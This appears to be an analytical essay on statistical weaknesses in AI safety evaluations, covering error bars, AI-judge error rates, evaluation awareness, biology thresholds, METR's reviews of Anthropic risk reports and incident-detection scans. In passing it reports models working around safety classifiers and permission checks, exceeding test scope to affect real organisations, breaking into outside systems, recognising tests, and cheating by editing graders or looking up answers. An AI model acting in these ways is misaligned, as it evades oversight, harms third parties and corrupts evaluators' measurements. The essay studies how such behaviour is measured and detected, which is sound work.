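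To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs this many independent runs of each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Reliably distinguishing 3.1% from 3.3% takes about 120,000 runs per model, while distinguishing 3.1% from 39% takes about two dozen. With 1,000 runs per model, the evaluator could reliably detect a rise from 3.3% to about 5.9% but would often miss a smaller one. The improvement on Mythos 5 therefore hardly needs an error bar, but the improvement on Opus 5.5 is not evidence of a real difference unless the test used a very large number of runs.

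Anthropic calculates margins of error for some results. The September *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) describes a slightly lower score on election integrity as "within the margin of error". This comparison is at step 2 because no published test of the margin has been found.

Other rates don't account for cases the detector misses. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) reports that monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with those checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the monitor catches only one such case in ten, the true rate could be nearly 0.1%.

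The simplest remedy is to publish the counts, so that readers can calculate the uncertainty themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a hacking challenge, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The UK institute had deliberately left internet access on. These counts give an exact 95% interval of 10% to 36%, which applies to further runs under the same conditions, with the model's cyber safeguards off, and not to ordinary use.

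### One scenario in 25

The security startup Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.0% and 62.8%, respectively.

If 25 scenarios are run equally often, an agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others will score 4%, and one that always cheats in two will score 8%. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon could therefore come from a single scenario, however many times Gray Swan ran it. Real agents are probably less extreme. But with the correlation of 0.3 assumed in earlier examples, even unlimited runs of 25 scenarios would leave a margin of error of about four percentage points around a rate of 4%.

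That margin applies to tasks of this kind in general. The ranking could be almost exact for these particular scenarios, and no choice of method would erase the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

### Two measures of test recognition

The UK AI Security Institute published the 96% figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, according to cheema's post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

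The figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The institute's test counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In Anthropic's pipeline, an investigator first examines each audit transcript using tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of a test seems to have influenced something it did. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

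This judge has no known published error rates, and they would affect the comparison. If it caught 80% of the true cases and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, the correction formula for AI judges would put the true shares at about 38% and 27%, compared with the reported 43% and 36%. The increase from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 would then be 12 points instead of 7. The measurement would reach step 4 if researchers ran the pipeline on one of the existing models trained to recognise evaluations, using versions from before and after that training.

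cheema has a more basic complaint, which is that Anthropic's system card offers little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. Without one, nobody can say how far the other rates in the card carry over to real use.

### A biology threshold with no published score

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It treats its recent models as having reached the lower one, which concerns known weapons. The higher one concerns new weapons, and Anthropic defines it as the ability to stand in for rare expert talent. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher threshold, "with some uncertainty", and reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2.

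Some evidence on Mythos 5.2 comes from exercises in which people with relevant expertise used the model on a difficult research problem. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

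The exact interval for 13 out of 16 is 54% to 96%, but sampling error is a smaller problem here than the fact that participants were guessing how they would have done without help. Only a comparison group working without the model could show whether they were right. The system card mentions teams, so the low feasibility scores probably come from fewer separate reports than there were participants. If one team in ten could get something dangerous out of the model, a scenario with eight teams would include no such team 43% of the time.

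Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, but doubts that the method will catch a sudden advance beforehand and asks what score would have changed the decision. Without a fixed rule for turning results into a verdict, a tester can't measure how often the verdict is wrong. The graders are easier to test than the verdict. An organiser could slip in reports on a harmless problem, some with solutions that laboratories have shown to work and some with subtle fatal flaws, and check whether the scores distinguish the two.

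### What METR made of "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and causes a catastrophe. Anthropic grades most steps of the argument in words. For example, it considers severe and pervasive unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support this one, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely".

These claims make a strong case only if they would fail for different reasons. If the odds of misalignment start at even and each claim divides them by three, four independent claims lower the probability of misalignment to 1.2%, but four that depend on the same assumption lower it only to 25%. Two of the four limitations Anthropic lists are that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden capabilities, than the company believes. Either could undermine more than one of the supporting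 claims.

In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

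METR was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk, so a reassuring result from them should lower a reader's estimate of the risk only a little.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The review is useful, but it leaves the claim at step 1 because the reviewers assessed an argument and did not run Anthropic's methods on models with known flaws.

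METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, with access to extensive private data, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Outsiders can hardly settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

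Words such as "low" are hard to score against events. Anthropic had earlier rated the misalignment risk "very low", and raised it to "low" after models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. Because the earlier rating had no number attached, nobody can say whether those incidents counted against it. The UN's climate panel ties its words to probability ranges, so that "unlikely" means at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. A company that did the same could, with enough forecasts of checkable events, find out whether the events it calls "unlikely" happen as rarely as the word implies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

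### A scan that found its four known cases

The one claim at step 4 has only just reached it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where its models had broken into real outside systems during evaluations. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and that set contained a fourth case.

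Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Four detections out of four give an exact 95% interval of 40% to 100% for the detection rate. Even that interval overstates the evidence, because all four incidents arose in evaluations built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. They are closer to one independent case than to four. Anthropic could plant a few hundred altered transcripts of different kinds and count how many the scan finds. The first scan also missed an incident that was outside its 141,000 transcripts, so no calculation on those transcripts could have revealed the failure.

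### How common error bars are

Arawjo cites a survey on how few benchmark papers report statistics. It appears to be *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review led by Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks it reviewed from leading conferences, 16% used statistical methods to compare models. The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, so it can't show how safety evaluators in particular behave.

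In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or only on pass/fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. 72 benchmarks specified which risks they left out.

Yu and colleagues also object to calling a benchmark rate the "probability" of unsafe behaviour. They suggest bringing it closer to real use with a simple conversion:

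calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

Their worked example uses Claude 3 Haiku, and two of its four results don't follow from the formula. For violence and extremism, a refusal rate of 0.806 and a share of 0.79% give 0.15%, but the published figure is 1.15%. For sexual content, the formula gives 0.90%, but the published figure is 0.12%. Correcting these figures reverses the order of the two largest categories. Even careful critics of other people's numbers make such mistakes, and testing the calculation on a case with a known answer would catch them. The conversion also assumes that the benchmark's prompts are typical of real queries in each category, and no interval around the refusal rate would account for error in that assumption.

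Software partly explains why error bars are missing. Arawjo found that almost no tools for small evaluations report uncertainty. Two popular industry tools, promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave, did not when Arawjo wrote, and Arawjo's own earlier tool drew bar charts without error bars. Arawjo's newer package, evalstats, chooses an interval automatically. Arawjo tested that choice from start to finish in simulation because methods that work separately can fail when combined. An evaluator whose design resembles those simulations can start at step 3.

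### What officials ask for

In proposed guidelines, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST, the US standards agency, ask evaluators to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals and to reduce the errors of AI judges. Arawjo welcomes the guidelines but notes that they recommend no methods for small samples or for AI judges. Some academics go further in their guidelines and suggest bootstrap comparisons, but these often failed in Arawjo's simulations when there were few items. An evaluator can therefore follow the official advice and report an interval but still be at step 2.

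New audit and reporting requirements are coming at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois has passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, says it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, under the voluntary accord they signed at the White House. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January.

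Statistical validity isn't among these headline duties, and no requirement to test error bars has turned up in any of the three. Auditors might still look at it, depending on what they audit against. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will pass an evaluation whose intervals contain the true value far less often than stated, as long as the framework allowed those intervals. If the framework promised a known-answer test, the auditor would have to ask for the results.

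### Is the missing testing a problem?

A faulty interval doesn't change a safety decision when the result is far enough from the threshold, and evaluators could argue that this is usually the case. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 3.1% of 1,000 runs, spread evenly over 25 scenarios, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario. The textbook interval ends at 4.2%, while the correct interval for scenarios of this kind ends at about 6.9%. Both are below a safety limit of 10%, so the decision is the same. If the limit were 5%, an evaluator using the textbook interval would clear the agent, while one using the correct interval would not.

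The reply works only for evaluators who have specified a limit and know roughly how wrong their interval could be. For the biology threshold, no published score marks the limit. For very rare harms, the estimates in earlier examples were too low by a factor of ten or more, which would use up most safety margins.

A better defence is that the largest uncertainties aren't statistical. NIST has collected examples of models cheating in evaluations. Some edited the tests that graded them, and some looked up the answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. A confidence interval with perfect coverage of the inflated score would not have corrected the inflation. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report also have little to do with sampling error.

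Because a simulation contains only the problems the tester thought to include, this is a good argument for going beyond step 3, though a weak one against testing itself. One of NIST's own examples is a known-answer test. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, on which an honest agent can't succeed. The true score is zero, so every pass is cheating, and some leading models cheated in most cases. Planted effects can expose non-statistical errors that refining a formula would not.

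A coverage test depends on the design of an evaluation and hardly at all on the model, so a developer can run it before the model exists and reuse the result. This answers the remaining objection, which is that developers are under pressure to release and a test that delays a safety evaluation by weeks might leave less time for the evaluation itself. Anthropic issued system cards for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks, and much of the testing was of the same kind each time, so one simulation of each recurring design would have been enough for all three.

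Tests with planted cases take longer because they need graders' and experts' time, and they have to be repeated when the judge or the monitoring tool changes. But some can be run earlier than the last days before a release. METR (2026) dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model.
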